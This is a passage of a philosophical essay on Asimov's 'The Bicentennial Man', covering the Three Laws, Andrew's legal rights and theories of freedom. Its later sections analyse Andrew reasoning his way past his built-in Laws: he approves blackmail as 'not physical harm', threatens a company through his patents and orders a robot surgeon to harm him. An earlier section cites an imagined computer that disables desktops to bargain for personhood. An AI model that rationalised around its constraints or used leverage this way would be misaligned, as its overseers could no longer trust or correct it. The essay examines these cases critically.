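Andrew may also have lost a second kind of protection, though Asimov does not raise the point. An owner can firmly instruct a robot never to let strangers damage it, which gives the robot an order to weigh against theirs. But after the ruling, Sir promised to give Andrew no orders except "Do as you please." Taken literally, that was also an order, and Andrew did not want to undress by the roadside. By then, however, the order was more than forty years old and Sir was dead, so it could hardly have outweighed one shouted at Andrew in person.

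### Changing one Law at a time

A human in Andrew's place could have refused the orders, run away or fought back. The table shows which of these Andrew could have done under various changes to the Laws, assuming the men had also ordered him not to resist.

| Change to the Laws | Refuse to take himself apart | Run away | Fight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No | No | No |
| Remove the First Law | No | No | No |
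| Let the First Law permit self-defence | No | No | No |
| Remove the Third Law | No | No | No |
| Remove the Second Law | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank the Third Law above the Second | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exempt orders that harm the robot from the Second Law | Yes | Yes | No |

Removing the First Law would not reliably protect Andrew. He could then hit the men, but they could still order him not to resist, and he would have to obey. They could also order him to attack George while George ordered him to attack them, and the result would depend on who gave the firmer order.

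Removing the Third Law would change nothing here, because it already ranks below the other two. Strengthening it without moving it above the Second might not help either. The early robot story *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) describes a robot on Mercury with an unusually strong Third Law that is ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. The order drives it towards the selenium, the danger drives it away, and it gets caught in an endless loop. If Andrew had got stuck between an order and his own safety in the same way, the men could still have fetched their tools and taken him apart.

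If the Third Law ranked above the Second, Andrew could have run away once the men threatened to take him apart. He would still have had to undress, since that did him no damage. With that ranking, though, robots would also refuse dangerous work such as mining, and U.S. Robots could not sell them for it. A narrower change would let robots refuse only orders that would harm them without protecting any human being. The law that George's campaign later won put a similar limit on the people who give orders and did not change the robots' brains.

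Removing the Second Law would have helped Andrew most, because he could have ignored the humiliating orders as well as the dangerous ones. Requiring robots to obey only their owners would have helped him just as much, since he had no owner, but it would have left every other robot at its owner's mercy. The First Law would still have prevented Andrew from fighting back, so a few strong men with tools might have held him down and dismantled him. His two attackers had no tools and found him heavy, so he would probably have got away. To be as safe as a human being, he would have needed changes to both the First Law and the Second.

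### Domination and the kind master

In court, Little Miss had objected to a power that her family hardly used. The political philosopher Philip Pettit bases his theory of freedom on that kind of objection. In *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, Pettit (2002) defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as subjection to another person's arbitrary power of interference, even if that person never uses it. He calls this view republican because he traces it to the Roman republic.

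In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one person interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. His use of "arbitrary" has changed somewhat. In 2002 he called a power arbitrary if nothing forced its holder to respect the interests that the other person avows or would readily avow. In 2026 he uses the word to mean unchecked, so that the holder can interfere more or less at will. On either definition, the holder's good character does not remove the power, because what matters is what the holder is able to do.

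Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Pettit describes a master so gentle and gullible that the slave can "run rings around" him. The slave does almost everything he wants, but only because the master allows it, so he is not free. Pettit also quotes Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, who held that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave.

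Andrew's last twenty years as property fit this example closely. Nobody in the family gave him an unwelcome order, but any of them could have. Sir's later promise to stop giving orders would not make Andrew free on Pettit's account either, because Sir still had the power to give them. The ruling was still a real gain, because it removed the powers that came with ownership, and Sir could no longer sell Andrew or hand him back to U.S. Robots.

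The strangers had nearly complete power over him. For Pettit, the degree of domination depends on how easily and how arbitrarily someone can interfere, and in how many choices. The two men only had to speak, nothing checked them until George arrived, and Andrew could refuse only orders that would harm a human being. An order also restricts Andrew more than a threat restricts a person, because he cannot disobey and accept the penalty. In Pettit's example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics, the worker could still speak and lose the job.

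Strangers could already command Andrew before the ruling, but his owner had a reason to keep them away from him. The ruling reduced the Martins' power over Andrew and also removed one of the few checks on everyone else's power over him.

On Pettit's view, the two men dominated Andrew even though they met him only once, for a few minutes, because even a mugger dominates his victim. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, disagrees. She argues that if being able to interfere is enough for domination, a gunman in a park dominates everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. But if he dominates only the person he actually threatens, domination is the same thing as interference. She concludes that domination requires a lasting power that comes from laws, norms or practices which systematically favour some people over others. A husband has such power where the law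 lets him control his wife, while a mugger may have only a gun and an opportunity.

The men on the road were opportunists, but they had power over Andrew because U.S. Robots designs every robot to obey human beings and society accepts the arrangement. Anyone else who came along would have had the same power. Gädeke could therefore probably agree with Pettit about Andrew, although her own examples concern laws and customs, not the design of a brain.

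Andrew does not seem to have thought of this danger when he set out, but Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. The person with the power must know they have it, however, and the tall man plainly did.

### Freedom as non-interference

The main rival view is that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos, 2021) quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who said that we are normally called free to the degree that "no man or body of men interferes with" our activity. On this view, Andrew was largely free during the twenty years when the Martins refrained from interfering with him, and lost his freedom when the tall man told him to undress.

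The rival view easily explains why the men on the road were so much worse than the Martins, but Pettit can explain it too. He ranks domination with interference, which is what happened on the road, as the worst case. Domination without interference, as with the Martins, is less bad, and interference without domination, such as a fair law that restricts everybody, is less bad still. The rival view has more trouble with the court case, because if Andrew was already free when the family left him alone, ending their ownership gave him very little.

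Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, describes how Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of non-interference, answer the example of the kind master. They say that the slave is unfree because the master would probably interfere if the slave stopped behaving submissively. Applied to Andrew, this answer makes his freedom depend on how likely people were to interfere with him. The Martins had not interfered for twenty years and were unlikely to start, but a robot in clothes who walked alone among strangers ran a much greater risk. The answer also implies that Andrew became freer as the Martins proved more reliable, even though they could still order him to do anything they liked. Pettit would say that Andrew had to worry about people's power to interfere as well as the likelihood that they would. That power remains even when the likelihood is negligible.

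Goldwater offers a different defence. He thinks Pettit, Carter and Kramer are all wrong to suppose a master can ever refrain from interfering with a slave. A prisoner sitting in the middle of his cell is unfree even when he isn't touching the wall, because the wall restricts his choices the whole time. Goldwater argues that being a slave restricts a person's choices in the same way, whatever the master does.

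The Second Law resembles a cell wall in that it permanently removes one of Andrew's options, disobeying an order, whether or not anyone gives him one. But a wall confines a prisoner all day, while the Second Law does not stop Andrew from doing anything until somebody gives him an order. If nobody did, he could spend years at home doing what he liked. Pettit's theory is best at describing this dependence on other people's decisions.

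The two accounts also assign blame differently. Goldwater notes that a prison wall can take away freedom because people design and maintain it for that purpose. By this reasoning, U.S. Robots has interfered with Andrew ever since it built his brain. Pettit's theory focuses on everyone who can take advantage of what the company built. The judge who freed Andrew dealt only with his owner, not with the company or the people who could exploit its work.

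### Anderson's argument from cruelty to animals

All of this assumes that Andrew's freedom matters for his own sake. The argument Anderson takes from Kant does not need this assumption, because it condemns the Three Laws on the ground that cruelty to robots may make people crueller to one another. Kant's own example is a dog that has served its master faithfully for years. The master should look after it in old age because doing so helps him maintain the attitude he owes to people who have served him well.

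Anderson points out that Kant's argument relies on an unstated assumption. Treating a dog badly will affect how someone treats people only if the dog is like a person in some important way. She therefore gives the argument more weight for humanlike robots. But she does not infer that Kant would have given robots the same status as humans, since he allowed people to use animals for their own purposes as long as they didn't mistreat them.

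That last concession weakens her case against the Laws. Kant wanted the dog to have a kinder master but did not want it to stop obeying. His argument counts against a Second Law that makes robots obey cruel orders, but not against obedience as such. Exempting orders that damage a robot would answer much of the objection, though the exemption would also have to cover humiliating orders, since making a robot undress for fun could harden people too.

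Anderson says that Andrew resembled human beings in his appearance as well as in how he functioned, but Andrew still had a metal body when the men attacked him. His clothes were the most human thing about his appearance, and the tall man called him disgusting for wearing them. Here, resemblance seems to have provoked the men's cruelty rather than their sympathy.

Whether cruelty to robots spreads to people is a factual question that the tall man's calling George "pudgy" cannot settle. Researchers would have to compare how people treat others before and after they mistreat robots. It would also help to compare these people with others whose robots obey ordinary orders but refuse harmful ones, because they could then trace any difference to the kind of obedience the Second Law requires. They would also have to rule out the opposite effect, in which people take out their anger on robots and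 so treat each other more gently.

Even a clear effect might not be enough to condemn the Laws, because they also prevent robots from hurting people, and someone would have to weigh one harm against the other. Anderson sets a much lower standard, requiring respectful treatment if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse towards each other, which might make it wrong even to smash a shop-window dummy.

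If she is right, people in Andrew's world should have grown harsher as millions of obedient robots came into use. Asimov gives little sign of that. The Martins had given Andrew more orders than anyone else had, but they stopped giving him unwelcome ones long before the court freed him.

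## What Andrew's legal rights were worth

### George's campaign

George was ready to forget the attack. He told his mother, Little Miss, that the two men had done no damage in the end and that he didn't know who they were. Little Miss, who was eighty-three, was furious. She reminded him that the family owed its comfort to Andrew's earnings, and said she would not have Andrew treated as "a wind-up toy". She told George to set up a test case, a lawsuit meant to make a court settle a general question. She wanted him to get the regional courts to rule in favor of robot rights and the legislature to pass the bills needed, and to go to the World Court if he had to.

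George took on the case to soothe her, then found it complicated enough to be interesting. He planned the strategy and left the daily work to his junior partners, especially his son Paul. Asimov never gives the facts of the test case or says who won it.

Andrew neglected his history of robots to study the legal arguments, and he changed the plan. George had told him after the attack that people had always been afraid of robots. Andrew observed that courts and legislatures were unlikely to work hard for robots while people feared them, and asked whether something should be done about public opinion. So Paul stayed in court while George gave speeches.

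In a speech to a convention of news editors, George said the Second Law gives every human being "a fearsome power" over every robot, including the power to make it destroy itself. He asked whether people would treat an animal that way, and said that even an inanimate object that has served them well deserves some consideration. Robots can also reason and joke with people, he said, so people who work with them as friends should give them some of the benefits of friendship. He wanted people never to give an order that harms a robot unless human safety absolutely requires it. Since robots have three Laws to protect men, he thought men could accept "a law or two to protect robots".

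George correctly identified the source of people's power over robots, which his mother had failed to do in court. His appeal to good service is close to Kant's example of the faithful old dog, which Anderson quotes, but it doesn't protect a new robot that hasn't served anyone yet. The appeal to friendship is better, since a new robot can reason and joke too. Still, the exchange he proposed was very uneven. Robots are bound by Three Laws they never agreed to and cannot break, while people would choose their own law and could break it whenever they liked. George also didn't challenge the requirement that robots obey. He asked people to use their power decently, which was probably as much as he could ask of a public that relied on millions of robots.

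### What the law covered

The World Legislature passed the robot-protection law on the day Little Miss died at ninety, about seven years after the campaign began. The law barred people, under certain conditions, from giving orders that would harm robots. Asimov calls it "endlessly qualified" and its punishments "totally inadequate", but says it established the principle.

The principle covered more robots than the freedom ruling did. The ruling protected only minds that could understand freedom and want it, whereas George had asked for a rule about all robots, including those that people owned. In *The Legal Rights of Robots*, the California lawyer Freitas (1985) explains how unusual such a rule would be. At the time, a man who maliciously wrecked his own computer committed no crime, because the law protected owners and not machines. Freitas thought that legislators might eventually need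 statutes against "cruelty to robots", although he was thinking of people who shoot them.

Even if the law had been in force, it would have done little about the attack on the road. Only an order for Andrew to take himself apart would clearly have been illegal, and the men never got as far as giving it. The final act may also have covered the order to undress, since Paul later refers to a "law against the humiliation of robots" and Gizmodo's *Am I Not A Man and A Brother?* describes the campaign in the same terms. But George's speech and Asimov's summary of the law mention only harm.

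Somebody would also have had to find the two men, whom George could not identify. The only witnesses were George and Andrew. Freitas doubts that courts would trust a robot's testimony, because somebody could have altered its memory.

Some time after the law passed, Andrew hired a car and went alone to see Paul in town. Paul asked anxiously whether he'd had any trouble. Andrew said he hadn't expected any, because the law protected his rights. Paul reminded him that the law was "unenforceable, at least under most conditions", and warned that Andrew's clothes would get him into trouble again. Paul later explained to the president of U.S. Robots that a vague offence is hard to prosecute when the people who decide on guilt don't generally disapprove of it.

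Andrew had been right about public opinion, but George had only persuaded people to accept a principle. They were still unwilling to punish anyone for ignoring it. The president of U.S. Robots replied that the company had understood this from the start. It had opposed the campaign, and Paul thought the reason was obvious, since customers might not want to buy a robot that had rights.

### Why a duty is weaker than a power to refuse

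The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained a century ago that even experienced lawyers misunderstood the word "right". The MIT Press Reader's *2020*, an essay on whether robots should have rights, begins with the four things he thought it could mean: claims, powers, privileges and immunities. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) explains how some of these are related. When one person has a claim, another has a duty to him, and the two words describe the same relationship from each person's side. When one person has a power, another is subject to it unless he has an immunity.

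In Hohfeld's terms, George's law gave robots a claim, because it gave people a duty not to issue certain orders. It gave robots no immunity, because a speaker who broke the law still had the power to make Andrew obey. These terms fit the Second Law only loosely, since Hohfeld was describing legal relations.

George's law forbade orders that would harm a robot, but the Second Law still made Andrew obey them. The law could therefore only punish the person who gave the order after the harm was done. A company has the same problem if it forbids a clerk to write cheques for more than a thousand dollars but its bank pays whatever he signs. It can prevent the loss only if the bank can refuse the larger cheques.

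This matters most when the harm is quick or permanent. A man who orders Andrew to take himself apart breaks the law by giving the order, but Andrew still has to obey. A court might fine the man months later, but Andrew, the main witness, would already have been dismantled. If Andrew could refuse, he would be safe at once and would not need a jury's sympathy.

Legislators could not have given Andrew the ability to refuse harmful orders. Even if they had freed robots from any legal obligation to obey such orders, his brain would still have responded to them.

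The law professor Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, calls the Three Laws "a self-executing slave code". A robot's own brain enforces them, whereas the law that protected robots depended on people to report the offence, find the offender and convict him.

Hubbard begins his article with an imaginary machine in a much stronger position than Andrew. A university's computer system announces that it is a person and refuses to be a slave. It offers seventy per cent of its capacity in exchange for power and upkeep, and until the university agrees, desktop computers will not work while they are connected to the internet. Shutting the system down would be difficult, costly and useless. The machine can bargain before any court has recognised it because it can withhold its work, whereas Andrew, even after winning a court case and a statute, could not refuse an order to stand on his head.

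The duty was still worth something. It may have deterred people who cared about obeying the law, and it gave rescuers a legal objection to raise. George had to bluff the men on the road, but after the law passed, he could at least have told them that the order they were planning was illegal.

### The brain that owned a body

Andrew got more from the law when he made a claim against U.S. Robots. He wanted the company to replace his metal body with an android one that would look human down to the texture of its skin. The company's president, Harley Smythe-Robertson, had spent his whole tenure dealing with robot rights and was unhappy to see him.

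U.S. Robots now leased its robots and called them in for replacement by their twenty-fifth year. Smythe-Robertson told Andrew that he was an embarrassment, and that the company would have replaced him long ago if it had not sold him outright. Andrew replied that the company needed the owner's consent to replace a robot, and that he owned himself, so he had come to ask for the replacement.

The judge's sentence had not gone that far, since it left open who owned Andrew, if anyone did. Even George had told the men on the road that Andrew was "no one's robot", but Andrew now claimed to have an owner.

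Hubbard defends the same right, which he calls self-ownership, and traces it to John Locke's idea that everyone has a property in his own person. He would grant it to any artifact that can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of itself and a plan for its life, and can live in a community with others. He treats wider civil and political rights as a separate question. Andrew's case supports that separation, because owning himself let him consent to an operation but did not protect him from strangers' orders.

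Smythe-Robertson objected that if the company replaced Andrew, Andrew would cease to exist, and there would be no owner left to receive the new robot. Paul replied that Andrew's personality was in his positronic brain, the one part that nobody could replace without creating a different robot. The brain was therefore "Andrew the owner", and every other part of him was its property, which the company could replace and deliver to the same owner.

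Freitas similarly argues that a robot's mind can be separated from its body, so its rights should belong to its software, not its hardware. But software can be copied, so he has to ask whether every copy of a criminal program is guilty of the crime. Paul avoided that problem by identifying Andrew with one particular platinum-iridium brain, so only one robot could claim to be Andrew.

The law does not normally treat a man's arm as something he owns, like a coat, and anyone who breaks it commits an assault. Paul's theory has the odd result that, if Andrew's body was only property, breaking his arm was only property damage. Even that would have been an improvement for Andrew. The tall man had reassured his friend that they were not damaging property, but on Paul's theory they would have been damaging Andrew's.

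The theory also identified Andrew with the part of him that contained the Three Laws, so he could own all his limbs and still have to move them when a stranger told him to.

### Suing one company

Smythe-Robertson admitted that U.S. Robots had made androids that worked well. The company had never sold any, because they were expensive and a market survey found that people would not accept robots that looked so human. He refused to make one for Andrew, saying it was against public policy. Paul answered that there was no law against it, then threatened a lawsuit based on the company's replacement policy.

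Andrew's lawyer, Paul Charney, said the company gave anyone who had owned a robot for more than twenty-five years the right to a replacement, and even insisted on it. He argued that Andrew's brain owned Andrew's body, which was much older than that, and that it wanted an android replacement and would pay any reasonable fee. People humiliated Andrew for wearing clothes on a metal body, although the law forbade humiliating robots. If the company refused him a new body, the humiliation would continue, and Andrew would sue.

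Paul's case was weak. The company used its policy to get old robots back, and Paul treated a condition it imposed on customers as something they could demand. Those customers leased their robots, so it isn't clear that the company had promised anything to an owner. It had also never offered to replace an old robot with a kind it didn't sell. Paul also said that people frequently humiliated Andrew, but Andrew had recently told him that the attack on the road was the only trouble he had ever had.

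Paul's threat to sue did not depend on the strength of the case. He conceded that the public would not ordinarily support a robot, but people also disliked U.S. Robots, perhaps because of its wealth and worldwide monopoly. Andrew was rich, would live for centuries, and had no reason ever to stop fighting. Smythe-Robertson reddened and began to protest that Paul was trying to force him. Andrew got the body, though he needed a full minute to approve of Paul's tactics.

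None of the obstacles to prosecuting passers-by applied to a suit against the company. Andrew knew whom to sue, and he could rely on his own lawyer to bring the case. The company would have had to defend its refusal in public, where its unpopularity would help him. The company could also give him what he wanted, whereas a fine for a bully would not have made Andrew any safer on his next walk.

Andrew's money was essential to the worth of his legal rights. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) considers a proposal to make self-driving cars legal persons, so that accident victims would claim damages from the car. He calls this "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. His worry is about people with claims against machines, but lack of money is also a problem for a machine with a claim against people. Andrew's right to sue would not have frightened anyone if he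 had been unable to pay for a long case.

Chesterman also mentions writers who compare artificial intelligence with the Roman *peculium*, which let a slave manage property without having legal personality. Andrew's first bank account was similar, since Sir could have kept all the money. Now Andrew had his own income and the backing of a law firm whose senior partners had grown up on his earnings. The other robots covered by George's law had neither, so they could not have done what he did.

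Paul's argument also set no precedent, because no court ever heard it. The company later redesigned its robots so that none of them would make such a demand. A lawsuit was not much use either once something seemed to have gone wrong. Paul had promised to ruin the company if it damaged Andrew's brain in any way, and after the operation Andrew stammered and hesitated over the simplest movements. Paul wanted to sue, but Andrew told him he could never prove malice. Andrew was sure he was well, and he recovered over the following months.

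In his new body Andrew became a familiar sight in the libraries, and the few people who knew he was a robot left him alone. The body probably protected him better than the statute did, because strangers who took him for a man had no reason to give him orders. But it protected him only by hiding what he was, and anyone who recognised him as a robot could still have ordered him to lie down on the floor.

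## How Andrew lived and acted under the Laws

The Laws affected Andrew even when nobody gave him orders. They and the rest of his programming influenced what he wore, how far he could walk from home and what he could bring himself to say. Over more than a century of freedom, he learned to do things he could not have done just after the ruling, although nobody altered the Laws in his brain.

### Human laws and built-in Laws

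When Sir asked how a robot could be free while still bound by the Three Laws, Andrew asked whether human beings weren't bound by laws too. Sir said he wasn't going to argue and left the room, so nobody in the story tests the comparison.

Susan Calvin, the robopsychologist in many of the robot stories, would have given Andrew some support. In "Evidence", another story in *The Complete Robot*, she explains why it is hard to prove that a politician named Stephen Byerley is a robot. She says the Laws match the principles behind many of the world's ethical systems. People have an instinct of self-preservation, which corresponds to the Third Law. A good person defers to proper authority, as the Second Law requires, and risks his life to save others, as the First Law requires. If Byerley keeps all the rules, he may be a robot, or he "may simply be a very good man".

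But Calvin says only that a good person is "supposed to" behave in these ways, whereas a robot must. She adds that if Byerley breaks any of the rules, he is not a robot. That test wouldn't work for a human law, since a citizen who steals is still a citizen.

Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), an analysis for computing professionals, quotes a similar remark by Frude that a robot's circuits physically prevent it from breaking the Laws, which as mere rules would be as easy to break as a country's laws. Clarke adds that breaking them should "never even enter into a robot's mind".

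People can also help make their laws. Andrew did this when he studied the legal arguments for George's campaign and suggested that George appeal to the public. He had no part in making the Three Laws, which U.S. Robots built into his brain before he could have an opinion about them.

People can also judge a law unjust. Clarke mentions a robot in one of the novels that cannot, because it thinks an unjust law is a contradiction. Andrew was more open-minded, since he had asked a court to change the law in his favour. Yet he never called the Second Law unjust, even while helping George, who asked in his speech whether people's power over robots was just.

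Andrew also never asked anyone to remove the Second Law. He redesigned almost every other part of himself, but when Paul assumed that he was going to take up robopsychology, he replied that he had no desire at the moment to study positronic brains. Perhaps he was content with the Laws, or perhaps they kept him from wanting to change them, since a Law built into the brain could prevent a wish, whereas a statute only gives people a reason not to act on it.

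Andrew might have done better to compare the Laws to a person's character. A kind man may be unable to hit a child, and nobody thinks he is less free because of it. The First Law could be part of Andrew's character in the same way, especially if he approved of it. The Second Law is harder to defend this way because what it makes him do depends on who is giving him orders, and a man whose conscience worked like that would not be governing himself.

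### The first years of freedom

Sir's last order, "Do as you please", left everything to Andrew's judgment, which was as much freedom as an order under the Second Law could give him. Other people could still tell him what to do. Clarke discusses an order at the opposite extreme, in which a robot's master forbids it to move, speak or hear until he says its name again. The robot sits completely still, but Clarke points out that a human being given such an order would use common sense and attend to bodily needs in the meantime.

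George soon ordered Andrew to stop calling him Little Sir. Ma argues in *Desire as Intelligence*, an essay on what makes Andrew an intelligent being, that orders like this one do not threaten his autonomy but help him move from serving the Martins to meeting his own needs. This reading is fair to George, who meant well, and Andrew may have been glad to drop a servant's form of address, but George never found out whether he was. Andrew still used the name Little Miss because she had refused to let him call her Ma'am, so in both cases the human chose the name.

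George could have said that Andrew was welcome to use his first name. Andrew knew the difference between an order and a hope, so this wording might have left him a choice. Anyone who wanted to respect his freedom had to avoid phrasing a wish as an order, a precaution people don't usually need with their friends.

Opinions could influence Andrew almost as much as orders. He preferred a shoulder chain of glittering plastic, but he wore polished cedar for his walk to the library because George had called wood more appropriate. A person might take the same advice, but Andrew's brain also contained "a carefully detailed program concerning his behavior to people", which let him change his habits only in tiny steps. George's smile and the stares of Andrew's customers inhibited him, and open disapproval could set him back months. He was most reluctant to wear clothes when he thought Little Miss might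 visit, although she had done more than anyone else to free him.

None of these people had ordered him not to dress. Asimov describes the program separately from the Three Laws, so removing the Second Law might have let Andrew refuse orders but left him as timid as before.

Some people did not accept that Andrew was free. He was incapable of resenting this, although "there was a difficulty about his thinking process" when he thought about it. Resentment is partly a judgment that someone had no right to act as he did, and Andrew seems to have come close to that judgment without being able to hold it against anyone. A manufacturer would have good reason to build robots this way, since a robot that cannot resent people is unlikely to take revenge. It also meant that other people had to be angry for him. After the attack on the road, Little Miss was furious, while Andrew only wondered how anyone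 could fear robots.

Andrew's decision to walk to fetch his own books that day had followed from his own idea of freedom, and it had excited him so much that he had to switch in a coil to control his rising electrical potential. A hundred feet from the house, "gathering resistance" brought him to a halt. He switched the coil out again, but this didn't help enough, and he could continue only after going home to leave a note saying where he was going.

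Asimov does not say what caused the resistance. It may have been the First Law, if Andrew thought his disappearance would distress the family. It could also have been the Third Law, since he might get lost or damaged and a note would help somebody find him. Or he may have had a servant's habit of reporting where he was. A man might leave the same note out of courtesy, but he could also go without doing so.

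The note saved Andrew because George found it and went after him. The resistance was therefore good for him, but it also kept him from deciding, as a person could, that a walk alone was worth the risk of nobody knowing where he was.

### What became easier

By the time Andrew went to see Paul in town, some years after Little Miss died, he could disapprove of a human being without much unease, as long as he didn't say so aloud. He disliked Paul's heavy makeup, for example. He could even write down his disapproval, and he was sure that this had not always been so.

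During the same visit, Andrew asked Paul to get him a meeting with the head of U.S. Robots by hinting that the family's law firm might otherwise campaign for more robot rights. Paul asked whether that would be a lie. Andrew said it would, and that he could not lie, so Paul would have to make the call. Paul told him he was getting more human all the time.

The Three Laws do not mention lying, although Clarke quotes a later novel in which a robot must prefer truth to untruth when either would do about the same harm. Whatever prevented Andrew from lying did not stop him from persuading someone else to lie for him.

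At the meeting, Andrew took a full minute to agree to Paul's threats because he believed he would be approving lies, blackmail and the humiliation of a human being. He told himself twice that this was "not physical harm" and managed a faint yes.

The First Law forbids a robot to injure or harm a human being, and it does not limit this to physical harm. Clarke describes an early story in which a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it thinks the First Law protects their feelings too. Andrew had once been almost as careful, putting off asking for his freedom for years because he was afraid of hurting Sir. When he later wanted a new body, he adopted a narrower definition of harm, which most people would call rationalising if a human being did it.

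After Paul's death, Andrew did his own bargaining. He brought Alvin Magdescu, the company's director of research, a design for a combustion chamber that would let Andrew get energy from food instead of atomic cells. Magdescu thought the operation was too experimental and advised him to stay as he was. Andrew replied that Magdescu had no choice. The same devices could go into human bodies, and Andrew controlled the patents, so he could set up a rival business. If the company operated on him, it could use the patents, but only once enough time had passed to show that the operation had worked.

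This time Andrew felt "scarcely any First Law inhibition". He was learning to reason that what looked like cruelty might be kindness in the long run, and he thought with satisfaction that Paul could not have done better. His reasoning was close to a human character's cynical version of the First Law, quoted by Clarke, in which a robot must not hurt anyone "unless he can think of a way to prove" that it is for the person's own good.

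Andrew had a point. Magdescu lived to at least ninety-four with artificial devices doing the work of his liver and kidneys, and Andrew's patents had made the new generation of such devices possible. But Andrew was bargaining for his own operation, and a robot that misjudged the long-term consequences could use the same excuse.

Magdescu's words, "Remain as you are," were phrased as an order, and George's wish about his name had once been enough to make Andrew obey. But Magdescu had just said he was giving advice, which may be why Andrew could ignore him. Clarke observes that a robot must distinguish orders from casual requests, and that the force of the Laws varies with its programming, its experience and the circumstances. Andrew may have become better at recognising advice, or the Second Law may have weakened in him.

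Later, Andrew spent five years on the Moon in charge of twenty human scientists, who never questioned his orders. When he came back, he told Simon DeLong, the head of the law firm, to set up a meeting with an important legislator. DeLong replied that Andrew hardly needed a go-between. "No. You arrange it," Andrew said, not realizing that he was giving an order to a human being.

Ma takes this as a sign that people now respected Andrew's wishes as if he were human. It also shows how much his manners had changed. The Three Laws had never forbidden him to give people orders, so the program that governed his behaviour towards them had most likely held him back, and years of practice had apparently weakened it.

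DeLong promised to do what he could, but he could have refused if he was willing to upset a very rich client. Andrew's orders to people worked like any employer's. If DeLong had given Andrew an order, the Second Law would still have applied.

### The order to the surgeon

Andrew went to a robot surgeon for the operation that would make his brain run down, because he did not trust any human surgeon to be skilled enough or willing to do it. The robot took him for a man and refused, because the operation would plainly damage him.

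Andrew was both the patient and the one giving the order, which ought to have made the operation impossible:

- If he was a human being, the First Law forbade the surgeon to harm him, and it outranked any order he gave.
- If he was a robot, the First Law did not protect him, but the Second Law did not require the surgeon to obey him either.

Andrew told the robot surgeon that he was a robot too, so the First Law did not stop it from operating on him. But his looks and firm voice suggested he was a man, so the surgeon obeyed his order under the Second Law. Clarke finds a milder case of this confusion in a later novel, where an ordinary robot reacts more slowly than usual to a robot that looks human.

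The surgeon was also too trusting. Even if robots cannot lie, human beings can, and a man who wanted to die might well claim to be a robot. The surgeon could safely believe Andrew only if he was a robot, in which case it did not have to obey him. Asimov makes the surgeon a robot of limited capacity that does not even recognise its famous patient.

Andrew, too, had to think of himself as a robot to undergo the operation that he hoped would make him a man. If he had believed that he was already human, the First Law should have stopped him from harming himself.

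Within about a year the law declared Andrew human, so the robot surgeon had fatally damaged someone who would die as a man. In "Evidence", Calvin says that if a robot killed a madman to save a houseful of people, the conflict might drive it mad, and it would need psychotherapy. Andrew's surgeon had harmed him without saving anybody, but Asimov never returns to the surgeon, and Andrew does not mention what the order might have done to it.

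Andrew had used the same power over the surgeon that the two men on the road had used over him. Like them, he spoke firmly to a robot that had already objected, and got his way. The order did not damage the surgeon's body, and Andrew had first asked whether it minded taking orders, and it did not. But he still made it do something it believed it must not do.

George's law may also have forbidden the order, since carrying it out would harm a robot. But the law had many exceptions, and it is unclear whether it applied to an order from one robot to another. If Andrew did break it, he did so without comment, whereas he needed a separate way past each of the built-in Three Laws.

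### The death of his aspirations

Even with the surgeon's obedience, Andrew might have been unable to go through with the operation, because the Third Law required him to protect his own existence. Chee Li-hsing, a legislator who had supported his campaign, raised this objection when he told her afterwards what he had done. Andrew replied that he had chosen between the death of his body and the death of "my aspirations and desires". He said that letting his body live at the cost of "the greater death" would have violated the Third Law.

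This argument depends on what "existence" means in the Third Law. If a robot's existence consists mainly of what it hopes for and cares about, it fails to protect itself when it gives up its hopes, even if its brain keeps working. Some people see their own lives similarly, such as a campaigner who risks death for a cause because he thinks abandoning it would leave him with nothing worth protecting.

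But Andrew had earlier agreed with Paul that he was his positronic brain. The operation slowly drained that brain, so by Paul's account it was killing Andrew himself, and "the death of my body" is a misleading description.

Andrew's hopes might have survived if he had refused the operation. They would have gone unsatisfied, perhaps for a very long time, but he could have lived for centuries and tried again with other legislators.

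He also told Li-hsing that if the operation did not win him recognition, it would at least end his striving, and that this would be worth it too. In that case he would have lost both his life and his aspirations, so the Third Law argument holds only if the operation won him recognition.

Still, Andrew went through with the operation and denied to Li-hsing that he had violated the Third Law, so his own brain had apparently accepted the argument. It does not seem to have done so easily. He had known for a long time that it might come to this, and he put off giving the order by asking the surgeon questions. He also arranged to live until his two-hundredth anniversary, which he described as a weakness. This may have been the Third Law's last effect on him, or he may just have wanted to see the day.

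He could have avoided the problem if a human being, such as DeLong, had ordered him to have the operation. The Second Law outranks the Third, and Clarke notes that a robot apparently has to obey an order to destroy itself. Sir's instruction that Andrew do as he pleased might even have been enough, if it still applied so long after Sir's death.

Andrew's own wishes had no authority under the Laws. Only the Third Law protects a robot's interests, and the only interest it covers is survival. Andrew therefore had to describe what he wanted as a kind of survival, even though getting it would kill him.

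### Whether he could have done otherwise

Anderson thinks Andrew's creativity shows that he could have done otherwise, and her main example is the Third Law argument. She contrasts him with the story's later, more predictable robots, which follow rules only because of their programming.

In a note, she says that philosophers disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means, and that some of their definitions are compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. According to one familiar definition of this kind, a person could have done otherwise if he would have acted differently had he wanted to. By this definition, Andrew could have gone without the operation, because he would not have visited the surgeon if he had wanted to keep his long life. But he could not have kept his clothes on when he was ordered to undress on the road, because the order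 would have made him take them off however much he wanted to keep them on.

Andrew may therefore have been responsible for some of his actions and not for others. This helps reconcile Anderson's claims that Andrew could have done otherwise and that the Laws forced him to live as a slave.

Andrew's need for excuses supports a less hopeful reading. He could approve blackmail because it was not physical harm, threaten Magdescu's business because cruelty might turn out to be kindness, and arrange his own death because the alternative was a greater death. He never says that he did something a Law forbade. A human lawyer also has to argue in terms of the law, but he can still break the law if he loses the argument.

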